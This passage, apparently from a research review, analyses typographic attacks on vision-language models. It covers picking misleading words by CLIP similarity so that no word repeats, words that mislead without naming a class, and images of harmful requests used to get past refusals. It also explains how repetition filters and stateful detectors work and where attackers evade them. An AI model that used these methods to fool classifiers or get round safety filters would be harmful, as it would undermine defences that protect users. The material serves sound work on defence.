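| None | 72.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 27.7 | 52.9 |
| Random category | 66.0 | 27.3 | 26.8 | 25.6 | 36.4 |
| Category named by LLaVA-1.5 | 50.9 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 25.3 | 27.9 |
| Category retrieved with CLIP | 38.9 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 25.9 |
| Category and description from GPT-4V | 31.8 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 22.4 | 19.7 |

On average, categories picked with CLIP did slightly more damage than categories suggested by LLaVA-1.5. This supports choosing words by similarity, with evidence from a different research group, different images and mostly different models. The choice of word mattered most for GPT-4V, the strongest of the four models: a random category lowered its score by 6.7 points, and the category retrieved with CLIP lowered it by 33.8. But LLaVA-1.5 was misled more by its own suggestions than by CLIP's. MiniGPT-4 hardly reacted to any of the attacks, which Qraitem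 and colleagues attribute to its poor reading ability.

Adding a sentence hurt performance the most, though not always because it made the wrong category more believable. When the researchers replaced the sentence with one written for another image, GPT-4V did about as well as with no sentence. The other models did worse than with the category name alone, so for them more text had an effect even when it didn't fit the image.

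These figures are mainly of historical interest, because all four models date from 2023. They also aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' success rates, because Qraitem and colleagues included images that the models got wrong without any attack and used questions that were already hard. The questions listed the true category alongside the wrong ones that the various methods had produced.

### Words and logos that name no class

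All the attack texts so far name a possible wrong answer or are closely associated with one. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, searched for words and logos that mislead without spelling out a category. They collected about 87,000 candidates from CC12M, a dataset of web images and captions, and discarded any text that matched a category name. They then pasted each candidate onto images from other categories and counted how often the model switched to the category under attack:

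impact score(a, c) = images labelled c after adding a / images to which a was added

This measure is close to text effectiveness, but it counts only targeted successes and is calculated separately for each category. Ten images per category were enough for a stable estimate, so the search took much less computation than the number of candidates would normally require.

Many of the most effective texts were misspellings or near matches. "Senors" led models to label people as seniors, and "cRown" steered them toward brown hair. Others were words associated with the label, such as "Retirement" for seniors and "katsu" for Japan. Among logos without text, brown ones and animal symbols steered models toward brown hair, and red-and-white designs steered them toward Japan.

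A pasted logo can also cause an error by hiding something important. To exclude such cases, Qraitem and colleagues covered the same area with a blank patch and kept only the images that the model still labelled correctly. By this count, single words or logos reached success rates of up to 90%, and some combinations of text and logos came close to 100%. Text worked best, followed by logos that contain text and then logos without it. The words and logos found with one model were up to 90% effective on others, and their effectiveness dropped most on a SigLIP model.

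The highest rates need some caution because two of the five tasks, telling men from women and recognising a smile, have only two possible answers. When the task is to name one of 1,000 objects, a misleading word has to compete with many more possible answers. Still, the results mean that attackers can choose from far more texts than a list of labels. This helps an attacker who can't use a word twice, and a filter that checks only for category names would miss "senors".

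### How close a text lies to its own picture

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) uses similar vocabulary but measures something different, comparing a text with a picture of that same text. The pictures showed 1,000 harmful requests from a safety benchmark in black letters on white, with no object to mislabel. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o judged that the model's answer contained anything useful for the harmful purpose.

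They scaled both embeddings, written E here, to length 1 and took the straight-line distance between them:

d = | E(picture of the text) / |E(picture of the text)| − E(text) / |E(text)| |

With JinaCLIP, one of the two embedding models in the study, the average distance fell from 1.265 for letters 6 pixels high to 1.090 for letters 28 pixels high. For embeddings of length 1, the distance d satisfies d² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so the similarity rose from about 0.20 to 0.41. The words were the same at every size, so the change must come from how easily the encoder can read them.

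As font size increased, attack success followed a similar pattern in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, rising quickly up to about 10 pixels and then levelling off. At 6 pixels, it ranged from 0.3% for GPT-4o to 23.9% for Qwen3-VL. In a blog post for Cisco, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues call font size a readability threshold.

Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93 for the four models and two embedding models. A correlation of −1 would mean that success falls in a straight line as distance grows. Most correlations were about as strong across ten conditions that kept the text at one size, including blur, noise and rotation. The weakest, −0.63 for GPT-4o with the second embedding model, narrowly missed statistical significance.

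These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one rests on only ten or twelve points, each averaged over the whole set of requests. The two smallest font sizes also account for most of the pattern. When calculated from only the published averages for 10 to 28 pixels, the correlations range from −0.59 to +0.80, and the positive ones mean that success was higher where the distance was greater. Once the text was large enough for the models to read, a smaller distance no longer reliably predicted more success.

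The distance also doesn't reliably separate successful requests from unsuccessful ones. Balakrishnan and colleagues grouped the requests by the method used to write them. At a fixed font size, the group with the smallest average distance, 1.07, never succeeded against GPT-4o, while a group at 1.12 succeeded 38.4% of the time. GPT-4o could presumably read both groups but refused the first more consistently. In a follow-up, Cisco researchers found that reducing the distance often raised the success rate, and traced the effect to both readability and refusals.

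The blog post suggests using the distance as a low-compute way to flag risky images for closer inspection. A large, clear picture of a harmless sentence would also lie close to its own text, so the distance can't identify harmful content by itself. A defender would have to compare each incoming image with a collection of known attack texts, and a new attack might not resemble any of them.

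## Giving every image a different word

If an attacker may repeat words, each image can get the word that works best on it. When every image needs a different word, the choices depend on one another, because a word used on one image can't be used on another. Wang and colleagues treated this as a matching problem with equal numbers of images and words, so the attacker has to use every word exactly once.

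### Five ways to match words to images

Wang and colleagues used the same 579 one-word ImageNet labels for which they had measured text effectiveness. They built five sets of images, using only photographs that OpenCLIP had labelled correctly. For each set, they drew 579 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random and took one photograph from each, which kept the set varied. In the attack, they wrote each word eight times, scattered over its image.

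There are 579 × 578 × ... × 1 ways to match the words to the images, a number with 1,350 digits, so nobody can try them all. Wang and colleagues compared five rules for choosing a matching. The names combine their abbreviations for image confidence (VIPP), text effectiveness (ATE) and text-image similarity (TextImSim):

| Strategy | Order of the images | Word for each image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rand | Random | A random unused word |
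| HighVIPP-LowATE | Highest confidence first | The least effective unused word |
| HighVIPP-HighATE | Highest confidence first | The most effective unused word |
| Rand-TextImSim | Random | The unused word most similar to the image |
| VIPP-TextImSim | Highest confidence first | The unused word most similar to the image |

Wang and colleagues expected the best results from HighVIPP-HighATE, which puts the strongest words on the images that are hardest to attack. HighVIPP-LowATE reverses this pairing to show how much it matters. Both methods rank words by how often they had produced a targeted success.

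The two similarity strategies skip an image's own label, since writing "pizza" on a picture of a pizza would help the model. Both are greedy, assigning each image the best word still available, so Rand-TextImSim cannot save a word for a later image that needs it more. VIPP-TextImSim tries to fix this by assigning words to the hardest images first.

In Wang and colleagues' illustration of VIPP-TextImSim, the model correctly labels images of a dragonfly, a baseball and a pizza before the attack, with probabilities of 99.8%, 99.5% and 98.0%. The method starts with the dragonfly and assigns it the closest word, "lycaenid", which has a similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for "damselfly" and 0.85 for "wing". It can't then use "lycaenid" for the other images, and it assigns "ballplayer" to the baseball and "sidewinder" to the pizza. After the attack, the model labels each image with its written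 word, with probabilities of 98%, 86% and 99%.

These similarities are much higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 that CLIP typically gives an image and a text, so the researchers may have rescaled them for the illustration. Rescaling wouldn't change which word each image gets, as long as it kept the words in the same order of similarity.

### Similarity beats general strength

VIPP-TextImSim had the highest success rate on OpenCLIP, but Rand-TextImSim was so close that ordering the images by confidence made no measurable difference. Both did much better than the other three strategies. HighVIPP-HighATE, which pairs strong words with hard images, did about as well as random matching. HighVIPP-LowATE did worse than HighVIPP-HighATE.

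The paper's abstract reports a 21% gain from matching by similarity rather than at random, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If random words misled the model on 60% of images, a gain of 21 points would raise the rate to 81%, while a relative gain of 21% would raise it to only 72.6%. The relative gain is always smaller because it is 21% of a rate below 100%, so the abstract supports a gain of at most 21 points. It also doesn't specify whether the figure refers to targeted or untargeted success.

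The two similarity strategies also raised the share of successful attacks that were targeted. This fits the geometric explanation of why similar words work, because a small push is more likely to end in a nearby word's region than in a third label's.

A person who sees "lycaenid" written on an image of a dragonfly can guess which mistake the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues point out that errors unrelated to the written word could be stealthier, because the text wouldn't reveal the attacker's intent. They don't establish what causes such errors.

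The similarity strategies are nearly tied, so an attacker who adds words to a stream of images one at a time would probably lose little by not knowing which images come next. Ordering by confidence requires the attacker to have the whole set before choosing the first word, but Rand-TextImSim can take images in any order and needs only the current image and a list of the words already used.

### Why strong words hardly help

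A short calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests why text effectiveness did so little. Suppose that the chance of misleading the model is the sum of an image effect a, which is larger for easier images, and a word effect b, which is larger for stronger words:

chance of success(i, t) = a(i) + b(t)

The expected number of successes is the sum of these chances over all n pairs. Since every image and every word appears exactly once, that sum is

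[a(1) + a(2) + ... + a(n)] + [b(1) + b(2) + ... + b(n)]

Every matching gives the same total, because changing the matching only changes the order in which the terms are added. For example, suppose three images have effects of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and three words have effects of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. Pairing the strongest words with the hardest images gives success chances of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Pairing the strongest words with the easiest images gives 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. Both add up to 1.5 expected successes.

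A matching can only do better than another if some words work unusually well on particular images. In the formula, this adds a term for each pair:

chance of success(i, t) = a(i) + b(t) + c(i, t)

The interaction c is the part of the chance that depends on the combination of image and attack text. Text effectiveness is an average over many images, and image confidence does not depend on the attack text, so neither can show that "sidewinder" suits a pizza better than a baseball. Text-image similarity has a separate value for every pair, so it can capture some of the interaction. Its success in the experiment suggests that the interaction is large.

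HighVIPP-LowATE did worse than HighVIPP-HighATE, so the simple sum, which predicts equal results, can't be exactly right. One likely reason is that no chance can exceed 100%. If the strongest word in the example had an effect of 0.80, putting it on the easiest image would give 1.10, which has to be cut to 1. The extra 0.10 is wasted, and a weaker word might have been enough for that image. The expected number of successes is then 1.8 with strong words on hard images, 1.7 with the reverse, and an average of 1.77 for random matching. This resembles the experiment, in which HighVIPP-HighATE was close to random and HighVIPP-LowATE did worse.

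The calculation also depends on the attacker having to use every word. An attacker with 579 images and several thousand words could leave out the weak ones, and text effectiveness would help decide which to keep. This is realistic, since the search for misleading words and logos by Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues started with about 87,000 candidates. The experiment therefore shows only that text effectiveness is of little use for distributing a fixed list of words among the images.

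A longer list of candidate words should help the similarity strategies too. Wang and colleagues note that their 579 words may not include the closest possible word for every image, and they recommend studying how the choice of these words affects the results.

### Why the order of the images may not matter

Letting the hardest images choose first sounds sensible, but confidence doesn't show which images most need to choose early. An invented example with three images and three words makes this clearer. The table gives the similarity of each word to each image:

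| Image | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

If words are assigned to images A, B and C in that order, A gets word 1. Because word 1 is taken, B gets word 2, which hardly resembles it, and C gets word 3. The total similarity is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.65.

If B is assigned a word first, then A, then C, B gets word 1, A gets word 2 and C again gets word 3. The total is 0.31 + 0.29 + 0.20 = 0.80, the highest of the six possible matchings. Losing word 1 lowers A's contribution to the total by only 0.01, but it lowers B's by 0.16.

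B should get its word first because its second-best word is a poor match. Image confidence is the model's confidence in the correct label, so it doesn't show how good an image's second-best word is. VIPP-TextImSim would produce the matching that totals 0.65 if A had the highest confidence and B the next highest, and the best matching if their order were reversed. If confidence is unrelated to how much similarity an image loses when it doesn't get its best word, ordering by confidence would give no higher total similarity on average than a random order.

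The images in the experiment may also have had good alternatives to their best-scoring words. For the dragonfly, "damselfly" scored only 0.02 below "lycaenid". The baseball's second-best word, "buckeye", was 0.04 below its best, and the pizza's, "tray", was 0.03 below. Three examples are too few to show what was typical of the 579 images, but the set-up makes good alternatives likely. The images came from different categories, so many of them would have had different best words, and 58 words were still available after 90% of the images had been assigned one. The order of assignment might matter more for 579 dog photographs, because the same few dozen words would fit all of them best.

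Total similarity is itself only a proxy for the number of successful attacks. A second invented example uses the push formula from the discussion of nearby words: the gap between the correct label's similarity and the attack text's, divided by 1 − r, where r is the similarity between the two labels. Here r is 0.7 for every pair, and writing a word on an image gives a push of 0.20. The push each word needs is in brackets:

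| Image | Correct label | Word 1 | Word 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder | 0.36 | 0.28 (0.27) | 0.24 (0.40) |
| Easier | 0.30 | 0.25 (0.17) | 0.22 (0.27) |

Assigning words in order of confidence gives the harder image word 1, the better word, and leaves word 2 for the easier image. The total similarity is 0.50, but both attacks fail because both need a push of more than 0.20. Neither word could have changed the harder image, so it is better to assign the easier image's word first. The total is then slightly lower, at 0.49, but one attack succeeds.

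This may be another reason VIPP-TextImSim gained nothing over Rand-TextImSim. Assigning words to hard images first helps when a good word is just enough to mislead the model, and hurts when even the best word fails. Across a large set, the two effects could cancel out.

An attacker could find the matching with the highest total similarity without trying every possibility, using standard methods from the 1950s. For 579 images, this takes little computation beyond calculating the 335,241 similarities between images and words. None of the five strategies does this, so the experiment doesn't show how well the best similarity matching would perform. It would be better still to estimate each pair's chance of success, taking the correct label's score into account, and maximise the total.

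### Does the matching work on another model?

In the main experiment, the attacker had full access to the model under attack. To test a weaker attacker, Wang and colleagues matched the words to the images with CLIP, using VIPP-TextImSim, and then gave the resulting images to InstructBLIP. They wrote each word only once, in 20-pixel black letters in a white space at the top of the image.

The researchers asked InstructBLIP to choose between the correct label and the attack text, listed in random order. To measure untargeted success, they would have needed to list all 1,000 ImageNet labels as options, but InstructBLIP performed poorly with longer lists. An open question would have avoided the list, but they would have had to match each free-form answer to a label, which could introduce errors.

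| | Random words | Words matched by similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the original images | 62% | 63% |
| Accuracy on the attacked images | 49% | 39% |
| Reported targeted success rate | 51% | 61% |
| Errors on the original images | 38% | 37% |
| Errors added by the attack | 13% | 24% |

The last two rows follow from the published accuracies. With only two possible answers, every mistake counts as a targeted success, including mistakes that InstructBLIP made before anyone wrote on the images. The reported rates of 51% and 61% therefore overstate the attack's effect. OpenCLIP had labelled the same images correctly, but InstructBLIP often got them wrong.

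Subtracting the earlier errors makes both attacks look weaker but makes the advantage of similarity look larger. The reported success rate with matched words is 1.2 times the rate with random words, but matched words add about 1.8 times as many errors. The added errors are a net figure, because a few images may have changed from wrong to right. The difference between matched and random words is unlikely to be due to chance, because even with a single set of 579 images, each accuracy on the attacked images would have a standard error of only about 2 points.

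InstructBLIP's performance on the original images is a more serious problem. It scored 63%, and random guessing would score 50%, so it showed little ability to do the task. A model that could answer only 26% of the questions and guessed the rest would get the same score. Accuracy was also about the same whether the wrong option was a random word or one chosen for its similarity to the picture. A model that used the pictures well should confuse a dragonfly with a lycaenid more often than with a random object. The question format may have caused many of the errors, and the researchers acknowledge that models are very sensitive to prompt wording.

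The results on the attacked images are still evidence that the writing had an effect. With matched words, accuracy was 39%, which is too far below 50% for guessing to explain, so the words must have drawn the model towards the wrong answer. With random words, accuracy was 49%, which is about what guessing would produce but 13 points lower than on the same questions without the writing.

In 2024 tests on InstructBLIP, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues had found a smaller advantage for similarity. A category chosen with CLIP lowered the model's accuracy by only about 6 points more than a random one did. One difference is that their random categories came from the same narrow subject as the picture, such as another breed of pet or another car model, while a random word in Wang and colleagues' test could be any of 579 very different objects. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues' random categories were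 therefore already fairly close to the picture, which left less to gain from choosing carefully.

The transfer result supports the idea that similarity reflects more than the quirks of one CLIP model. But InstructBLIP was a favourable target because it resembles CLIP. Wang and colleagues also chose it partly because it reads text in images better than some other models, such as MiniGPT-4, and so should be easier to mislead with words.

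### Text, questions and newer models

Using each word on only one image hides the attack from someone who compares images, but someone who looks at a single image may still notice it. In the CLIP experiment, each photograph's word appeared on it eight times, which few people would mistake for ordinary writing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how inconspicuous the attack can be. The single word above each picture in the InstructBLIP test looks more natural, but they didn't use that layout to compare the five strategies on CLIP. It is therefore less certain how much similarity matching improves an inconspicuous attack on CLIP.

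All the attack texts were single words. Phrases would give an attacker many more texts to choose from, making repetition easier to avoid. They might also behave differently. In the 2024 tests, believable sentences written by GPT-4V made wrong categories more misleading, and a similarity calculated from one word can't account for such a sentence.

The two-option question probably helped the attack as well. It listed the attack text as one of the answers, so InstructBLIP received the word in both the image and the question. A real user would rarely offer the attacker's word as an option.

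Wang and colleagues also tested only older models, none of them a leading commercial one. They expected models that read text well to be easy to mislead, but Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models understood writing in images better and were harder to mislead with it. Matching words by similarity could still help against such models, since in 2024 a category chosen with CLIP hurt GPT-4V far more than a random one did. But GPT-4o lost less than 3 points to SCAM's handwritten notes, so a well-matched word would have to be much more effective than an unrelated one to cause many errors.

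## How filters treat repeated and varied content

Putting a different word on each image helps an attacker only if someone compares the images, which Wang and colleagues expect operators of real systems to do. A filter generally has to allow images that contain writing, because many of these systems exist to classify things like road signs, advertisements and news pictures, but it can still detect the same word repeated across images. Wang and colleagues compare this repetition to attacks that add one faint pixel pattern to many images, where an inspector who knows the pattern can easily reverse its effect.

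The argument is plausible, but Wang and colleagues assume it without testing it. They did not build a filter, ask anyone to look through the images, or measure a detection rate. Their results show how well an attack still works when it avoids repetition, but they don't show how likely a repeated word is to get the attack detected.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) supports the claim that a filter can't treat all writing as suspect. It tested guard models, which check inputs for attacks, by having them look for planted instructions in on-screen text. One of them, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, flagged 47.7% of harmless cases. Most false alarms in the study came from models that quoted the text but didn't compare it with the user's instruction.

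*MPIDetector* (2026) reports almost no false alarms on 1,072 harmless images when a language model judges the intent of the text. But some of those images are yoga pictures from the Yoga-82 collection, which probably contain little text, so the result is weak evidence about harmless images that contain text.

### What each extra use of a word is worth

Wang and colleagues measured how much limiting word repetition weakens an attack. They let each word appear on at most one of the 579 images, then at most two, and so on up to ten. They compared putting the most effective words on the hardest images with matching words to images by similarity.

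Both strategies misled OpenCLIP more often as the limit rose. The strategy based on word strength improved faster, but the one based on similarity stayed ahead up to ten uses. Wang and colleagues show these results as curves and give no exact rates.

The reason for the faster gain is that repetition lets the attacker drop weak words:

| Uses allowed per word | Words needed for 579 images |
| --- | --- |
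| 1 | 579 |
| 2 | 290 |
| 3 | 193 |
| 5 | 116 |
| 10 | 58 |

If each word is used ten times, the attacker needs only the strongest tenth of the list. The words differ greatly in strength. Wang and colleagues call a word highly effective if its targeted success rate is above 20%, and minimally effective if it is below 5%.

In the earlier example with three images and three words, every matching gave 1.5 expected successes. If a word can be used twice, the attacker can replace the weakest word, which had an effect of 0.10, with a second copy of the strongest, which had 0.50, raising the total to 1.9. If a word can be used three times, the attacker can put the strongest word on every image, for a total of 2.1.

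Similarity matching can improve less because many images already have a good word or, like the dragonfly, a second choice that is nearly as close.

The curves also show how attacks would fare against a filter that limits repeated words. If the filter blocks a word once it has appeared on a given number of images, an attacker who knows the limit will stop just before it, and the curve gives the remaining success rate. Lowering the limit from ten uses to one reduces the attacker's success, especially if the attack relies on a few strong words. But even with one use per word, similarity matching did much better than random matching. A filter that only counts repeated words can't reduce success any further, because no words repeat.

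This reading assumes that the filter recognises every word and that the attacker has only these 579. A filter with a long memory would eventually block every word on the list. If it allowed each word twice, the attacker would run out after 1,158 images. With a longer list, the attack could last longer and use better words.

### Harmless words repeat too

A low limit also catches ordinary images. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmless images a day. A photo agency's watermark appears on 60 of them, "stop" on 25 pictures of road signs, a drink brand on 15, and "sale" on 8 shop windows. An attacker adds 20 more images. The table shows how many images a simple word counter would flag, with invented numbers throughout:

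| Flags a word found on | Harmless images flagged | Attack: one word on 20 images | Attack: four words on 5 images each | Attack: 20 different words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 30 images | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More than 10 images | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| More than 4 images | 108 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| More than 1 image | 202 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Even when the filter catches a whole attack, more than four in five of the images it flags are harmless. The strictest setting nearly doubles the false alarms and still misses the attack that uses 20 different words.

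The extra 94 false alarms in the last row are chance repeats. If 10,000 rarer words each appear on one image in 10,000, about 47 will appear on more than one image in a batch of 1,000, and only one or two will appear on three or more. A limit of two uses would therefore cause few false alarms for rare words, as long as the images are unrelated. But news events and advertising campaigns put the same unusual word on many images at once.

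The operator could exempt watermarks, brands and road signs from the count. This would remove most of the false alarms in the example, but it would also let an attacker repeat any exempt word freely. A system that classifies road signs would have to exempt "stop", even though the word could cause real damage on the wrong sign.

### How detectors compare images

Researchers have tested repetition detectors in detail against a different attack. In that attack, someone who can't see inside a model may send it thousands of slightly altered copies of one picture and use the answers to find a small change that produces a wrong label. Stateful detection looks for this probing by comparing each new image with stored earlier ones.

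Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used a small network to turn each image into an embedding of 256 numbers. They trained it to place an image close to its own rotated, shifted or brightened copies and far from other images. The detector stores the embeddings of each account's images and measures the distance from every new one to its 50 nearest neighbours:

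mean distance = (d₁ + d₂ + ... + d₅₀) / 50

If the mean falls below a threshold, the detector flags the account. The operator can then ban the account and delete its stored embeddings. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, if they arrived in random order.

Two probing attacks tested against the detector always succeeded eventually. One needed an average of 325,200 images and set off 6,377 alarms, while the other needed 14,720 images and set off 288. The detector has to store 50 images before it can flag the next, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 images. Both attacks set off alarms at almost exactly that rate. An attacker who lost an account at every alarm would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture successfully.

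*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the embedding with a fingerprint that a computer can look up quickly. Its system first rounds colour values into steps of 50, which removes very small changes. It then lays the pixels out in one row and slides a window along it. The window is 20 or 50 values wide, depending on the images. A hash function turns the contents of each window into a number that is practically impossible to reverse. The system keeps 50 of these numbers as the fingerprint and flags a new image if more than 25 match those of a single stored image.

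A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows of 20 values each. Changing one value affects at most 20 windows, so a slightly altered copy keeps most of the original's fingerprint. The fingerprints of two unrelated photographs have almost nothing in common.

Blacklight detected every run of five probing attacks, usually within seven images and always before the attack succeeded. It flagged less than 0.1% of ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 69% to nearly 100% of the individual attack images, while the 2019 detector flagged less than 2%. The older detector couldn't have exceeded 2%, because it deleted its stored images after each alarm. When Li and colleagues rejected every flagged image but let the attacker continue, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against the older detector and none succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 images.

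### The price of catching more

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved limits on how well such detectors can work. In their simplest model, an image is a list of d numbers. The detector rounds each to the nearest whole number and flags an image whose rounded list matches a stored one. The attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of β to each number. The detection rate then has a ceiling:

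detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5 / β))^d × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so the first bracket is the chance that the noise moves a single number by more than 0.5. With only one number per image, the ceilings are:

| Noise (β) | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.9% | 44.5% |

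Accepting more false alarms raises the ceiling, and larger changes by the attacker lower it. The formula is mainly useful as an illustration, because with thousands of numbers per image, the bracketed term raised to the power d is nearly zero at these noise levels and the ceiling is close to 100%.

A second theorem covers any detector whose distance measure roughly preserves the distances between images. For these detectors, the ceiling depends on how far apart harmless images usually are compared with the size of the attacker's changes. Hooda and colleagues also tested Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, on up to a million images. At every noise level, catching more attack images meant flagging more harmless ones.

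Harmless images can also be very similar, such as frames from a fixed camera, and a filter may flag them by mistake. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) reduced these false alarms by adding a second stage. Their first stage resembles Blacklight, but deliberately uses a looser standard for similarity and collects similar images into groups. Once a group has at least 15 images, the second stage takes the label that the model gave the first image and tracks the probability of that label through the group.

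During a probing attack, the attacker chooses each image based on the model's earlier answers, so the probability tends to drift in one direction. For harmless camera frames, the researchers expected the probability to vary without a trend. They used the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones, and flagged any group with a p-value below 0.025.

They tested each detector on 100 sequences of each of four types, with 50 images per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged with an ImageNet classifier:

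| Type of sequence | Blacklight, recommended settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Two-stage detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probing attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Random photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera frames | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but made it miss more than half the attacks. The two-stage detector avoided this trade-off because it used the model's answers as well as the images. It did less well when the researchers mixed attack images into a longer stream of photographs and camera frames, with an average false-alarm rate of 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight at its recommended settings. A slowly changing scene, such as a lorry crossing a camera's view, might also make the model's answers drift, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for some cameras.

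None of these detectors is secure against every attacker who studies it. Two probing attacks that Lee and colleagues adapted to Blacklight succeeded in 35% and 55% of ImageNet trials. Neither succeeded against the first stage of the new detector within 50,000 images, but a future attack might.

### From repeated pictures to repeated words

These detectors look for many versions of one picture. A typographic attack on a set of images puts words on many different pictures, so we can only infer from the detectors' design how they would treat it.

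The most basic difference is that the attacker doesn't need to probe the target model. Wang and colleagues used a copy of CLIP to choose every word in advance, and an attacker who does the same can send each finished image once. Chen and colleagues state that their method cannot detect attacks prepared without querying the target model. The second stage of the 2026 detector wouldn't help either, since none of the images depends on the model's earlier answers.

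Blacklight would probably miss even a repeated word, because the word covers too little of each picture. If the same word in the same place made 5% of the windows in two photographs identical, about 5% of their fingerprints would match, or two or three numbers out of 50. Blacklight requires more than 25 matches, so the matching area would have to cover roughly half of each picture. Lowering the threshold to two matches would flag many harmless pictures with similar skies or plain backgrounds.

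Detectors based on embeddings of whole images have a similar problem. The embeddings of two different photographs with "iPod" written on them are about as far apart as those of two different photographs without it. A threshold loose enough to flag the first pair would also flag a large share of harmless pairs.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest test of one shared element on many different pictures. In adversarial reprogramming, an attacker puts the same patterned frame around many pictures to make a classifier do a different job, such as sorting medical images instead of everyday objects. The frame filled about 20% of each picture. The 2019 detector raised 83% to 97% of the alarms it could have raised. The range was 68% to 89% when the attacker first designed the frame on another model and then refined it with fewer images.

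The detector may have reacted to the repeated queries rather than to the frame. To design the frame, the attacker sent dozens of nearly identical versions of each medical image, which is the pattern the detector was made to find. Zheng and colleagues also set the threshold with ordinary ImageNet photographs. Photographs of retinas or skin lesions resemble one another much more closely, so the detector might have flagged a hospital's harmless images too. Zheng and colleagues didn't report testing this.

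A filter for repeated attack texts would therefore have to read the words and then compare them as text, so its results would depend on how well it reads. *MPIDetector* warns that filters based on text recognition and fixed patterns often fail or raise many false alarms on noisy images. Exact matching would also miss misspellings such as "senors".

### Signals that survive varied wording

Different words can still leave other traces. The table lists several signals, harmless images that would also show them, and the closest test:

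| Signal | Harmless images that share it | Closest test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same font, colour and position | Captions from one news outlet, company templates | Email spam made from a common template |
| Same word many times in one image | Tiled watermarks, packaging | None in these studies |
| Text that contradicts the picture | Brand names, jokes, shop signs | Single-image defences, not a gatekeeper for sets |

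Email filters provide the best evidence on shared layout. In 2006, the share of spam that put its message in an image rose from 10% to 35%. Wang, Josephson and colleagues found in *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* that spammers usually made a template and varied it for each recipient. The researchers counted 17 kinds of variation, including changes to font, text colour, position and wording.

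Their filter starts with spam that other methods have already caught, such as messages sent to dummy accounts. It then looks for images that resemble a known spam image more closely than any of 100,000 harmless pictures does. The full system combines several such filters by vote. It detected variations of most kinds of image spam, with false alarms on fewer than 100 of 10 million harmless images (0.001%). An earlier method that examined each image separately caught about 81% of spam, but its false-alarm rate was 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms on 10 million harmless images.

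Comparing images can work even when the wording varies, as long as the rest of the image stays similar. In a typographic attack, the photographs differ and have only the writing in common, so a filter would have to isolate the writing before comparing its style.

Wang, Zhao and Larson made the added text easier to detect by using the same yellow, fully opaque font in the same eight places on every image in their CLIP experiment. Yellow contains no blue, so the text removes the blue from the pixels it covers. Suppose blue at one pixel averages 110 across ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 60, and a letter covers that pixel in 30% of the attacked images. The average then falls by 33. Across 579 images, chance alone would typically move the average by only about 2.5, so the text would stand out clearly even though every word is different. With 20 images, chance would move it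 by about 13, making the signal at a single pixel much weaker.

An attacker can easily vary the colour and position of added text, but Cheng and colleagues found that small or faint words do less harm. A filter that looks for clear added text of any colour should therefore be harder to evade than one that looks for yellow text in eight places, but it would also flag many more harmless captions.

Writing the same word eight times in one image is a stronger clue because a filter could detect it from that image alone, by reading the text and counting how often each word occurs. This check would find no repeated words in the layout that Wang, Zhao and Larson used for InstructBLIP, which has a single word above each image.

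A contradiction between the writing and the picture is closer to what makes the attack work than repetition is, and it remains even if every image has a different word, font and layout. *QuISE* uses a related clue by asking the model under attack which text in an image could affect its answer to the question. It checks one image at a time and doesn't need to find repetition. But it doesn't decide whether the image is an attack, and text that affects an answer is often legitimate, such as the name on a shop sign when the question is what the shop sells.

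Choosing words by similarity may also make contradictions harder to find. A filter that used CLIP to detect words that don't fit the picture would rate "lycaenid" on a dragonfly as a better match than a random word. It might even accept "sidewinder" on a pizza, because its embedding would have the same fault that the attacker exploited. A filter built on a different model might detect that mismatch.

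## Whether filters notice harm spread over several images

A filter can look for the added writing in a typographic attack, but an attack that splits a harmful meaning over several pictures may leave no such clue. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three pictures of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Each is unremarkable alone, but together they suggest an overdose. Repetition detectors don't help, because the pictures need not have anything in common.

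### Why separate scores aren't enough

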